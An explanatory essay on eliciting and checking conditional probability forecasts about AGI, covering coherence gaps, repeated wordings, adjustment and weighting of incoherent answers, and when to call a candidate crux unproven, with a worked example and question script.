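Counts help managers as well as students. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports that 39% of managers' answers were correct with counts and 20% with percentages. But Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, studied 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Weber and colleagues found that many people who fail with counts have turned them back into probabilities before calculating.

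Counts do not help with every display. In *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024) found no general advantage for counts when people had to give a joint probability, and percentages seemed to work better in a two-by-two table. They also list two earlier studies in which percentages did better. In one, 96% of answers were right with a table of percentages and 79% with a table of counts. In the other, the figures were 78% and 52%.

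In all these problems, people are given the numbers, while Ana has to estimate her own. The results therefore suggest how to show people what their answers imply, using percentages in a table or counts in a tree, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people who forecast in counts are more coherent. Counts are also awkward for very unlikely outcomes. For example, the superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* gave AI-caused extinction an average probability of 0.25%, or two and a half futures in 1,000.

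For small probabilities, a multiplier may be more natural. The forecaster states how many times more or less likely U would be if C happened. The multipliers for C and not-C must average 1 when weighted by P(C) and P(not-C), so if one is above 1, the other must be below 1. Ana's conditionals of 35% and 30%, divided by her P(U), give multipliers of 1.75 and 1.5, whose weighted average is 1.6.

People who think in multipliers can easily overlook that a multiplier cannot exceed 1 ÷ P(C), which is 2.5 for Ana. For the superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' survey, the question about AI systems taking away basic freedoms had a multiplier of 13.4. A single person could hold that figure coherently only if she thought the event was at most about 7.5% likely.

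An analyst could also ask how strongly C and U are related, instead of asking for conditional forecasts. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking people to judge how two quantities are related. Asking for the correlation, a number from −1 to 1, was the most accurate. People also found it the least difficult, and unlike some of the other methods, it did not lead to mathematically inconsistent answers.

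That last advantage is weaker for yes-or-no events. With Ana's P(C) of 40% and P(U) of 20%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.61, so an answer of 0.8 would be impossible. Few people have an intuition for what a correlation of 0.3 between compute growth and AGI would mean. But Clemen and colleagues also found that averaging the results of several methods can improve accuracy, which is a reason to ask about the relation in a second way. The easiest second question is whether learning of C would make U more likely, less likely or neither. Both of Ana's conditional forecasts for U are higher than her unconditional 20%, and a question about direction might make her notice this.

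### A format that guarantees coherence can hide confusion

If the analyst had given Ana the table at the start, any four numbers adding up to 100% would have fitted together. She might have entered the 14, 18, 26 and 42 above, which would have hidden her direct answer of 20% for AGI. Or she might have started from the 20% and split it into 14 and 6, hiding her forecast that AGI is 30% likely without continued growth. Compute growth changes her AGI forecast by 5 points in the first table and 25 in the second. Both tables pass every check, so the analyst could not tell which one reflects what she believes.

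The experiments with joint tables do not answer this objection, because answers can be more consistent without being more accurate. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* provides the best evidence of a gain in accuracy, but the researchers combined answers that students had given separately, so the study does not support requiring people to enter consistent numbers.

Molly goes further and treats inconsistency as information, arguing that a candidate must be quite informative if thinking about it changed someone's mind about U. But Molly scores candidates with a formula that compares each conditional with the stated P(U), so careless answers can raise a candidate's score. Both of Ana's conditionals are well above her stated P(U). Compute growth gets a score about 30 times higher with Ana's stated 20% than with the recombined 32%, even though her conditionals are the same in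 both cases and only 5 points apart.

The objection is a good reason not to use the table as the first or only question. The analyst can still show Ana the table after she has answered the questions separately, because the analyst will already have a record of the gap.

### The order of the questions

P(U) should come first, because it is the forecast Ana already held, and once she has pictured a world with far more computing power, she cannot give that forecast without being influenced by the picture. McCaslin and colleagues also began with P(U). The drawback is that people have thought least about the answer they give first.

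The analyst can make up for this by asking for P(U) again after the conditionals, before showing any calculation. If Ana now says 32%, thinking about compute growth has probably changed her mind, as it did for the expert in Molly's example. If she says 20% again, her beliefs still conflict, and the analyst knows to discuss this with her. With several candidate cruxes, asking again once at the end is enough, although it will not show which of them changed her mind.

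Her earlier answers should stay hidden until then. People who can see their own earlier answers will be more coherent, but some will simply calculate the last number from the others. That number is an implied conditional, with the same faults as one the analyst calculates.

The order of the candidates should vary at random from person to person, so that tiredness does not always affect answers about the same one. McCaslin and colleagues randomized the order within each half of their survey, with the earlier dates first. It is also sensible to vary which of the two conditionals comes first. It is less clear whether the questions need to follow the order in which people think about the events. Bruza and colleagues expected students who saw a sweet's shape before its colour to do better on questions that put shape first, but found no significant effect.

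### Show people what their answers imply

When a respondent's answers broke the weaker rule, the survey by McCaslin and colleagues prompted the respondent to revise them. With four answers, the analyst can apply the full law and show Ana the result: "Your other answers imply a 32% chance of AGI by 2035, but you said 20%."

Put that way, the message suggests that the 20% is the mistake. It is fairer to list the changes that would each close the gap:

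- raise P(U) to 32%
- lower P(U|C) to 5%
- lower P(U|not-C) to 10%
- lower both conditionals by 12 points.

Changing P(C) alone would not help. Ana will probably reject the 5%, since it would mean AGI is far less likely with more computing power than without it. She might believe any of the other three. She should also be free to change nothing, because if she has to make the numbers fit before she can continue, she may choose the easiest change instead of one she believes.

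It helps to know which answer the forecaster trusts least. In the experiment with the sweets, students rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 7, and each extra point was associated with an error nearly a fifth smaller. The link was real but weak, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.32. An analyst can therefore use a low rating to decide where to start asking questions, but not to justify changing the forecaster's answer for her.

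The analyst should keep Ana's first and final answers, with a sentence from her on why she changed them. Without the first answers, nobody can later tell whether a forecaster was coherent from the start or followed the prompts.

### Time per question and number of candidates

McCaslin and colleagues used three forms that took very different amounts of effort to complete. In the "short-fuse" round, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of 75 questions and gave only P(C) and P(U|C). In the main survey, the same people spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, more than four hours in all. The experts had less time and answered three or six questions.

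The quick round was a weak guide to the slow one. It eliminated a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. When the researchers later included that question in a supplementary survey, it was the most informative of all for the superforecasters. As a check, they had also picked two questions at random from the bottom half of the quick rankings. Both did poorly with the superforecasters again, but one had the second-highest score among the experts. In the quick round, colleagues who knew the experts' views well had stood in for them.

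The slow survey is not a firm standard either, because with so few people one extreme answer can put a question at the top. Still, one-minute answers should be used only to discard clearly hopeless candidates, and the analyst should keep a random few of the discarded ones to see what the filter misses. Three to six candidates at 10 to 20 minutes each seems a reasonable session for someone with other work to do, though no experiment has established those figures.

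For their third form, which they gave only to the superforecasters, McCaslin and colleagues took four of the best questions and asked about all sixteen combinations of yes and no. This can show whether two candidates matter only together, or whether one makes another redundant, but the number of probabilities needed grows quickly with each added candidate. A full description of four candidates takes 31: 15 for the scenarios (the sixteenth follows from the rest) and 16 for U. Asking about the four one at a time takes 13. With five candidates, the full description would take 63 and asking one at a time would take 16.

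Moskowitz and Sarin argue that the larger form is unnecessary because probabilities conditional on one event narrowly limit those conditional on several. This is true in some cases. Suppose C and a second candidate, D, are independent and each 50% likely, P(U) is 20%, and learning that either one will happen would raise it to 30%. The chance of U given both must then be between 40% and 60%. But if neither C nor D changes the forecast by itself, the chance of U given both can be anything from 0% to 40%. Questions about one candidate at a time will therefore miss pairs that matter only in combination. The analyst could ask people whether they know of such a pair, and use the larger form only for that pair.

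Molly suggests a reason not to give everyone the same list of candidate questions. A forecaster who thinks two questions both depend on how competent institutions are may treat them as one, while someone else may see them as separate. If Ana and Ben each propose two or three candidates and then answer each other's, the list will cover both ways of thinking.

### Long chains of conditionals

Some forecasts multiply a series of conditional probabilities. If an outcome requires six steps, and each is 70% likely given those before it, the chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. At 80% per step, it would be 26%. Critics call this method the multiple-stage fallacy because they think its answers are systematically too low. They accept the multiplication but doubt that people can supply the right numbers for it.

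One complaint is that the product leaves out other routes to U. It gives the chance that all six steps happen, which equals P(U) only if U cannot happen any other way. If U has even a 5% chance when some step fails, that adds more than 4 points to the 12%. The analyst can fix the omission by also asking for that chance, which is P(U|not-C) in the law of total probability, where C is the whole chain.

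It is hard to get people to update enough as they go along a chain of conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of four steps is 90% likely, and if it is hard, each is 30% likely. Any one step is therefore 60% likely, and four steps at 60% multiply to 13%. But success at the first step is evidence that progress is easy, so the second step should be 75% likely given the first, the third 84% given the first two, and the fourth 88% given the first three. The probability of all four is then 33%. A forecaster who says 60% every time has not taken the success of the earlier steps into account.

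Stating probabilities too close to 50% also makes the product too low when the steps are likely. If six steps each have a probability of 90%, their product is 53%, but if the forecaster states each as 82%, the product falls to 30%. When the steps are less likely than 50%, the same error makes the product too high.

There is good evidence that people err in the opposite direction when they judge a whole chain at once. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, explain that two events together can fit our picture of a situation better than one of them alone, which makes a detailed story seem more likely than its parts. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people directly for the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently gave a figure no higher than their figure for the least likely event, and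 the group as a whole greatly overestimated the probability.

If a forecaster's direct answer is higher than the product of her conditional forecasts, either number could be wrong. Fischhoff's events were independent, so his respondents had no need to update from one to the next. But the steps towards AGI probably share many causes, so the critics' worry that forecasters neglect to update seems well founded there, and the problem grows with every step. An analyst should keep chains to two or three steps and ask for the direct forecast too. Before each new step, the analyst can also ask the forecaster what she would have learned from the success of the earlier ones.

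### A question script

The script below is for one candidate. Each numbered question appears on its own screen, and earlier answers stay hidden until the review. The analyst randomizes the order of questions 3 and 4.

**These definitions stay visible throughout.** "AGI" means an AI system that can do at least 95% of the tasks in a linked list as well as a skilled professional, as judged by a named panel. "Compute keeps growing" means that the largest training run the linked database lists for 2028 used at least 64 times as much computing power as the largest it lists for 2025. We will check on 1 March 2029. If the database has closed or the figures are missing, the answer is no.

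1. Given everything you know today, how likely is it that AGI will exist by the end of 2035?
2. How likely is it that compute keeps growing, as defined above?
3. Suppose you learn on 1 March 2029 that compute kept growing. You learn nothing else about the years in between. How likely is it that AGI will exist by the end of 2035? Include the possibility that it already exists by March 2029. Take into account anything the news would lead you to infer, not only what the extra computing power would cause.
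4. Suppose you learn on 1 March 2029 that compute did not keep growing. You learn nothing else about the years in between. How likely is it that AGI will exist by the end of 2035? Again, include the possibility that it already exists, and anything you would infer from the news.
5. Compared with what you believe today, would learning that compute kept growing make AGI by 2035 more likely, less likely or neither? What about learning that it did not?
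6. Having thought about this, how likely do you now think it is that AGI will exist by the end of 2035? You do not have to repeat your first answer.
7. How confident are you in each of your answers, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very)?

**Review, with Ana's answers filled in**

You said that compute is 40% likely to keep growing, and that AGI by 2035 is 35% likely if it does and 30% likely if it does not. Out of 100 possible futures, compute would then keep growing in 40, and AGI would arrive by 2035 in 14 of those. Compute would not keep growing in the other 60, and AGI would arrive by 2035 in 18 of those. That makes 32 futures with AGI by 2035, but you said 20 both times we asked you directly.

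8. Do any of your answers now look wrong to you? You could change your overall forecast, either of the "suppose" answers, several answers or none. There is no preferred choice.
9. Please explain in a sentence or two what you changed and why, or why you left your answers as they were.

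## How to check the answers and what to do when they do not fit

Once Ana has answered the script, the analyst can check whether her four probabilities fit together. Some checks use only three of the answers and miss most mistakes. The strictest check requires her to answer the same questions again. If her answers fail, the analyst can return them to her, adjust them with a formula, give them less weight than other people's answers, or leave them out. This choice may affect whether compute growth looks like a crux.

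### Checks on a single set of answers

The weakest check is whether P(U) is possible, given P(C) and P(U|C). Ana's answers to those two allow a P(U) from 14% to 74%, so her 20% passes. Random numbers would pass half the time, so this check is mainly useful for old surveys that did not include P(U|not-C).

A stricter check is whether P(U) lies between the two conditionals. Ana fails because 20% is below both 30% and 35%. The check doesn't use P(C), so she can't have failed because of a poor estimate of compute growth. Three random numbers would fail two times out of three. But the check gets easier to pass as the conditionals move apart, so it is least useful for the candidate cruxes that look strongest. For example, if someone thinks C is 10% likely and gives conditionals of 80% and 10%, their recombined probability is 17%, but any P(U) from 10% to 80% would pass.

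The coherence gap detects these cases because it uses all four answers. Ana's is −12 percentage points. Points work well for outcomes of middling probability, but they make even relatively large gaps look small when the outcome is rare. For example, an invented forecaster, Hugo, puts human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.6%. He thinks a certain warning sign is 10% likely, and puts extinction at 5% if it appears and 0.5% if it doesn't. His recombined probability is 0.95%, so his gap is only −0.35 points, but the risk implied by his other answers is about 58% higher than the one he stated.

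Log-odds let us compare the two gaps more fairly. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Ana's stated odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25, and her recombined odds are 0.32 ÷ 0.68, or 0.47. The logarithms are −1.39 and −0.75, so her gap is −0.63. Hugo's gap is −0.46, equivalent to about 11 percentage points near 50%.

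| | Ana | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Stated P(U) | 20% | 0.6% |
| Possible range | 14% to 74% (passes) | 0.5% to 90.5% (passes) |
| Range between the conditionals | 30% to 35% (fails) | 0.5% to 5% (passes) |
| Recombined P(U) | 32% | 0.95% |
| Coherence gap in points | −12 | −0.35 |
| Coherence gap in log-odds | −0.63 | −0.46 |

Log-odds have drawbacks too. They magnify rounding, so a person who believes 1.4% and writes 1% has a gap of −0.34 from rounding alone. An answer of 0% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with a small number, which must be well below the forecasts under study. If the analyst raised any stated or recombined P(U) below 1% to 1% before taking logarithms, both of Hugo's values would become 1% and his gap would disappear.

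None of these checks reliably catches a forecaster who reads the questions causally, as Farah might with her licensing law. To catch this, the analyst can calculate Farah's causal answer, which was 22%, from her beliefs about fast and slow AI progress, and compare it with what she says she would believe on learning that the law had passed. If she also says 22%, she has probably answered the causal question.

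### Repeating the questions in other wordings

Ana's gap could be a one-time slip. Suppose the analyst asks all four questions again on two later occasions, in different words. The table shows two possible results, in percentage points.

| | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Average | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is consistently off | −12 | −8 | −16 | −12 | 11.8 |
| Ana's answers are unstable | −12 | +9 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

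The persistent gap in the last column is an estimate of how large the gap would be without the variation between wordings:

persistent gap = √(average gap² − variance between wordings ÷ 3)

We subtract a third of the variance because the average of three noisy gaps is rarely zero, even for someone whose beliefs are coherent. In the first row, the squared average is 144 and the variance is 16, so the estimate is √(144 − 16/3), or 11.8 points. In the second row, the squared average is 4 and a third of the variance is 37, so the difference is negative and we set the estimate to zero.

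In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) used this method to test whether seven language models obey the law of total probability. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. A typical problem describes newspaper reports on whether a fictional textile plant will close, along with each newspaper's record of past reports. The model has to work out four probabilities: that the plant will close, that one of the newspapers is careful, that the plant will close if that newspaper is careful, and that it will close if that newspaper is careless. The correct answers are 30.7%, 25.8%, 11.4% and 37.4%, which fit together. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so the model could not see its other answers, and asked some of the problems in three wordings.

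The table gives the results in log-odds. The average gap is the mean absolute gap across 90 problems in one wording. The other two columns come from the smaller set of repeated problems, so they can be compared between models but not with the average gap in the same row.

| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
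| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap of 0.08 amounts to about 1.5 percentage points. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but asking each question more than once reveals a difference. GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers would remove much of the incoherence. Gemini's gaps tend to stay on the same side of zero for a given problem, so asking again doesn't help. DeepSeek was nearly exact on most problems and consistently off on a few.

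The persistent gaps are rough estimates, based on 83 sets of answers per model. Only the gaps for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are reliably above zero. The gaps also mostly differ from problem to problem, so no fixed correction, such as adding 3 points to every direct answer, would remove them.

All seven models were nearly coherent on most problems that stated every number. The gaps were much larger on the hardest problems, which described the evidence only in words, such as "usually", and asked about a claim that depended on several others. Haiku's average gap there was 0.80. Forecasts about AGI are more like these problems, because nobody gives the forecaster any numbers.

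### Large gaps and wrong answers

Each problem had an exact solution, so Potash could also compare the models' answers with the truth. Within each model, direct answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was roughly two to five times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less.

Part of this relationship is mechanical, because if the direct answer and the recombined answer are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth. But two answers can agree and both be wrong. Even when the gap was 0.1 or less, the models' average errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, which is about 5 to 10 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

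The gap also does not show which answer to correct. When the gap was above 0.5, the recombined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all problems, the recombined answer was closer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Always replacing the direct answer with the recombined one would have made most of these models' answers slightly worse.

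### Measuring incoherence by guaranteed profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures incoherence by treating a forecaster's probabilities as market prices and calculating the largest profit a trader could guarantee. This extends the bets against Ana in the Dutch book example into a score for many kinds of inconsistency.

In Paleka and colleagues' market, a trader can change the price of a question from the forecaster's probability to a new one. If the event happens, the trader earns the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one. If it does not, the trader earns the same difference calculated for the probabilities of the event not happening. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. If the trader changes these to about 45% and 55%, the gain on one question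 exceeds the loss on the other by about 0.01, whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count an inconsistency as a failure if the guaranteed profit is 0.01 or more. They acknowledge that they had to pick some threshold.

For Ana's four answers, the maximum guaranteed profit depends only on her stated and recombined P(U):

−2 × ln(√(0.20 × 0.32) + √(0.80 × 0.68)) = 0.019

Her answers therefore fail by a factor of about two. Hugo's profit figure is 0.0004, so he passes easily, even though his gap in log-odds is not much smaller than hers. The measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100% than in the middle, but not sensitive enough for the 0.01 threshold to be useful for extinction risk.

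The measure uses the same unit for every rule of probability, so an analyst can add up the profits from different checks. It also shows how large an inconsistency is. Paleka and colleagues point out that nobody should discard an election model because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

### Which of these methods work for people

A language model can start each question with no memory of the others, but a person can't. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) note in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* that people are likely to remember their earlier thoughts and answers, so their repeated answers are not independent. If Ana remembers saying 20%, she may repeat it, making a careless first guess look like a persistent belief. Waiting a few weeks helps, but by then new developments in AI may have given her good reasons to change her mind.

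Three repetitions also give limited evidence when people's errors are as large as they seem to be. With random errors of 10 points in each answer, Ana's gap would typically be about 12 points even if her underlying beliefs were coherent. Averaging three independent sets of answers would reduce that to about 7, so an average gap of −12 points would be suggestive but not conclusive.

The models' scores are not a standard for judging people's forecasts either. Potash chose problems that had exact solutions, with answers between 10% and 90%. The link between gaps and errors may be weaker for forecasts of AGI, where everyone works from the same limited evidence and a coherent forecaster can easily be wrong.

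When people make the forecasts, comparing several candidate cruxes is a good substitute for repetition. Lindley and colleagues give the example of estimating the probability of a major energy crisis. A forecaster can estimate it directly, calculate it from the chance of an oil embargo and the chances of a crisis with and without one, or do the same calculation with a breakthrough in solar energy. They compare these estimates to a surveyor's bearings on the same point from different places, which never agree exactly but together locate the point better than any single bearing.

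Ana's answers about two more candidates would help to locate her mistake. If the recombined probabilities for the three candidates were 32%, 30% and 33%, her direct answer of 20% would be the outlier. If they were 32%, 21% and 19%, the problem would more likely be in her answers about compute growth. This comparison isn't proof, because a person who finds every scenario more believable once she has pictured it will put all her conditional probabilities too high. But it needs no extra questions in a survey that already covers several candidates.

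### Returning the answers to the forecaster

There are always many ways to make a set of answers coherent. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, say that choosing among them takes a further judgement about how far to trust each answer. They give the example of a US defence official who had to estimate how many Soviet soldiers were in Eastern Europe. He could multiply the number of installations by the number of soldiers at each, update an earlier count for growth since then, or scale up a reliable figure for part of Poland. The methods gave quite different results, and he could not use probability theory to decide which to believe.

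In a crux analysis, the forecaster is usually the best person to make this judgement, because the analyst wants to know what she believes. Besides showing Ana the ways to close her gap, the analyst can ask how much each of her four answers might change if she thought about it for another day. Brown and Lindley suggest using this stability to measure how far to trust an answer. If Ana says her P(U) of 20% might move by 15 points and her conditionals by 3, P(U) is the answer to change.

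Brown and Lindley also describe an easy way to keep inconsistencies from appearing, by asking only as many questions as the calculation needs. An analyst who skips P(U|not-C) and uses the implied conditional does this.

Returning the answers to the forecaster takes time, and she may change a number just to please the analyst. She may also be unavailable, for example if the analyst is working from an old survey. The other ways of handling incoherent answers don't require her help, but they replace her judgement with the analyst's.

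### Adjusting the answers to the nearest coherent set

Lindley and colleagues treat a person's stated probabilities as inaccurate measurements of coherent beliefs. They estimate those beliefs by least squares, choosing the coherent set of probabilities that minimizes the sum of squared differences from the stated ones.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we hold Ana's P(C) at 40%. Her recombined P(U) is 12 points above her stated one, so the adjustment must raise P(U), lower the conditionals, or do some of each. Least squares changes each answer in proportion to how much it counts in the law of total probability. P(U) counts fully, P(U|C) counts for 0.4 and P(U|not-C) for 0.6. The squares of these weights add up to 1 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 1.52, and 12 ÷ 1.52 is 7.9 points. The changes are therefore:

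- P(U) rises by 7.9 points, from 20% to 27.9%.
- P(U|C) falls by 0.4 × 7.9, or 3.2 points, from 35% to 31.8%.
- P(U|not-C) falls by 0.6 × 7.9, or 4.7 points, from 30% to 25.3%.

The adjusted answers fit together, since 0.40 × 31.8% + 0.60 × 25.3% = 27.9%. If P(C) could change too, it would fall by only half a point, and the other answers would barely change. After the adjustment, compute growth changes Ana's forecast by 6.6 points, compared with 5 points in her original answers.

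This calculation treats all the answers as equally reliable. If they aren't, the analyst can divide each squared change by the square of that answer's typical error, so that the less reliable answers change more. In the next table, the typical error is 3 points for a reliable answer and 10 points for an unreliable one. The last column is the difference between the conditionals in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

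| Which answers are reliable | P(U) | P(U given C) | P(U given not-C) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 27.9% | 31.8% | 25.3% | 6.6 |
| P(U) only | 21.8% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 8.9 |
| Both conditionals | 31.5% | 34.6% | 29.4% | 5.2 |
| P(U) and P(U given C) | 22.3% | 34.1% | 14.5% | 19.6 |
| P(U) and P(U given not-C) | 23.8% | 18.0% | 27.7% | −9.7 |

Every row is coherent and comes from the same four answers. Suppose the analyst had decided in advance to call compute growth a crux for Ana if it changed her forecast by at least 10 points. Compute growth would fail this test in the first three rows and easily pass it in the fourth. In the last row it would nearly pass, but with continued growth making AGI less likely instead of more likely.

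The result also depends on which probabilities the analyst adjusts. Ana's answers imply a 14% chance of both AGI and continued compute growth, and an 18% chance of AGI without continued growth. These add up to 32%, which is 12 points more than her P(U). The nearest coherent set for these three numbers raises P(U) by 4 points and lowers the other two by 4 points each, giving 24%, 10% and 14%. This is the set that scored slightly better than Ana's answers in every possible outcome. It implies a conditional probability of 25% with continued growth and about 23% without it, so compute growth now changes her forecast by less than 2 points.

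We therefore can't use that guaranteed improvement to decide whether compute growth is a crux. The proof in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* finds the better-scoring set by taking the nearest coherent one, using a measure of distance that suits the scoring rule. The theorem covers forecasts of events and does not extend automatically to conditional forecasts. The paper also proves that no coherent set beats another coherent set in every outcome, so before the outcome is known, accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

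An analyst who has to adjust answers without consulting the person who gave them should also publish the original answers and say how the result changes under different assumptions about which ones are reliable. Readers can't tell from a single adjusted number which assumption the analyst made.

### Giving incoherent people less weight, or leaving them out

Lindley and colleagues distinguish the aim of estimating what a person really believes from the aim of using the person's answers as evidence about the world. Weighting people by their coherence suits the second aim. It can improve a group's overall forecast, but it doesn't show what anyone's belief depends on.

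Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, compare several ways to set the weights. All of them start with the distance between a person's answers and the nearest coherent set, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For Ana this is about 0.097, or 9.7 points. One method then calculates a weight from this formula:

weight = e^(−β × distance)

The analyst chooses β, which sets how heavily to penalize incoherence. A coherent person always has a weight of 1. Ana's weight is 0.91 if β is 1, 0.38 if β is 10, and practically zero if β is 100.

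Suppose the analyst wants a joint forecast from Ana, whose adjusted P(U) is 28%, and Ben, whose coherent forecast is 60%. The ordinary average is 44%. Weighting with a β of 10 raises it to 51% by counting Ana's forecast for less. That may or may not be a better forecast of AGI, but it doesn't explain why Ana and Ben disagree, which is what the analyst was trying to find out.

Leaving out people whose answers are impossible has a similar effect and can also bias the sample. Suppose two people both think C is 40% likely and both put P(U|C) 10 points too high. The first is a sceptic whose P(U) is 1%. She says 11.5% for P(U|C) when she should have said 1.5%. Multiplying 11.5% by 40% gives 4.6%, which is more than her P(U), so her answers are impossible. The second person's P(U) is 30%, and he says 55% for P(U|C) when he should have said 45%. Multiplying 55% by 40% gives 22%, which is less than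 his P(U), so he passes. An analyst who drops impossible answers would exclude the sceptic and keep the second person, even though they made the same mistake.

An analyst can reasonably drop a person's set of answers if that person clearly misunderstood the questions and can't correct the answers. The analyst should then report how many sets they dropped, those people's P(U), and whether including these sets changes the main results.

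### Whether coherent people are more accurate

The case for adjusting or weighting answers depends on whether coherent answers tend to be more accurate. In most studies they do, but the relationship is weaker for the kind of question used in a crux analysis.

*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduces a questionnaire that measures how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. In three forecasting tournaments, people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts, and the score predicted accuracy better than any other individual or demographic measure in the study. This is good evidence that people who understand probability tend to forecast well. But a person's forecast of AGI can still be inaccurate when her four answers about it fit together.

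Earlier studies by Wright and his co-authors found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that these studies had too few participants to detect one. They also point out that the measure of coherence let errors in opposite directions cancel out, while the measure of accuracy did not.

Other studies have tested whether analysts can improve a group's forecast by using its members' coherence. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) presents a method for combining forecasts from experts who are incoherent or skip some questions, and reports gains over rival methods on real forecasts. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues asked people extra questions, then used the answers to adjust each person's probabilities and decide how much weight to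 give them. The combined forecasts were up to 30% better than a simple average.

Collins and colleagues reanalysed Karvetski's data, in which 58 students judged statements such as whether Neil Armstrong or Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon. They first adjusted everyone's answers, so that any further improvement would come from the weights. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%, and worked better when related questions were far apart in the questionnaire than when they were together. Their explanation is that someone who knows it was Armstrong will answer consistently however far apart the questions are, while someone who is guessing will not, so coherence helps to identify the people who know the answer.

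This explanation applies only weakly to forecasts of AGI, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive in the way that some people know who first walked on the moon. The second set of data is even less comparable to such forecasts. In it, 2,858 people estimated probabilities for two species of turtle from statistics they had been given, and weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%. The right answers followed from those statistics by Bayes' theorem, so anyone who reasoned coherently from them would also be accurate.

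Collins and colleagues also tested whether coherence on some questions identifies the people to trust on others. For general knowledge, it helped only a little, and only when the related questions were far apart. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that someone who is coherent about compute growth will forecast AGI better, or even the next candidate crux on the list.

The study of language models by Paleka and colleagues gives the clearest reason to be cautious about adjusting forecasts to make them consistent. Among the models they tested, all from 2024, those with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probability. They then built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to related questions to make them consistent. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules,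 and were no more accurate. Good forecasters may be consistent because they understand the subject, and adjusting a model's answers does not improve its understanding.

A coherent set of answers can also contain no information. In the turtle data, four people answered 50% to every question. Their answers fitted together, so they received high weights, but they were wrong by about 25 points on average. Karvetski and colleagues call the habit of saying 50% to mean "I don't know" the "fifty-fifty blip". If Ben gave 50% for all four answers about AGI, he would pass every check, and the analyst would report that compute growth has no effect on his forecast, even though he may have had no opinion.

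### When to report a crux as unproven

Before seeing any answers, the analyst should decide how much a candidate must change a forecast to count as a crux. For AGI by 2035, the threshold could be a difference of at least 10 percentage points between the two conditional forecasts. For rare outcomes, a ratio works better, such as requiring one conditional forecast to be at least twice the other.

After the review, the analyst lists every way of closing the gap that the forecaster has not rejected, and calculates the difference between the conditionals for each. If the difference is large enough every time, and in the same direction, the candidate is a crux for that forecaster. If it is too small every time, the candidate is not a crux. Otherwise, the analyst should report the candidate as unproven.

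Ana would probably reject lowering P(U|C) to 5%, but she might accept any of the other changes. Raising P(U) to 32%, or lowering both conditionals by 12 points, leaves a gap of 5 points between P(U|C) and P(U|not-C). Lowering P(U|not-C) to 10% widens the gap to 25 points. So we can't tell whether compute growth is a crux for Ana until she says which answer was wrong.

Hugo's warning sign counts as a crux for him whichever of his answers was wrong, even though his gap is almost as large as Ana's in log-odds. His conditionals are 5% and 0.5%, a ratio of ten. If he closes the gap by lowering the 5% to 1.5%, the ratio is still three. If he lowers the 0.5% instead, the ratio rises to about 45. Changing his P(U) leaves it at ten.

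The analyst should also report a candidate as unproven in two cases that the gap does not reveal. In the first, the analyst never asked for P(U|not-C) and calculated it from the other answers, which makes the gap zero automatically. In the second, the difference between P(U|C) and P(U|not-C) could easily be random error. If each conditional has a typical error of 10 points, the difference has a typical error of about 14, so a 12-point difference in a single set of answers proves little, even if the answers are coherent. The analyst should ask again later in different words, and call the candidate a crux only if the average difference is still large enough and clearly bigger than its likely error.

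For a group, the analyst should count the forecasters in each category instead of averaging how much the candidate changes their forecasts. If a candidate is a crux for five of twelve forecasters, not a crux for three and unproven for four, a reader can see how much the group's result depends on the four unproven cases.
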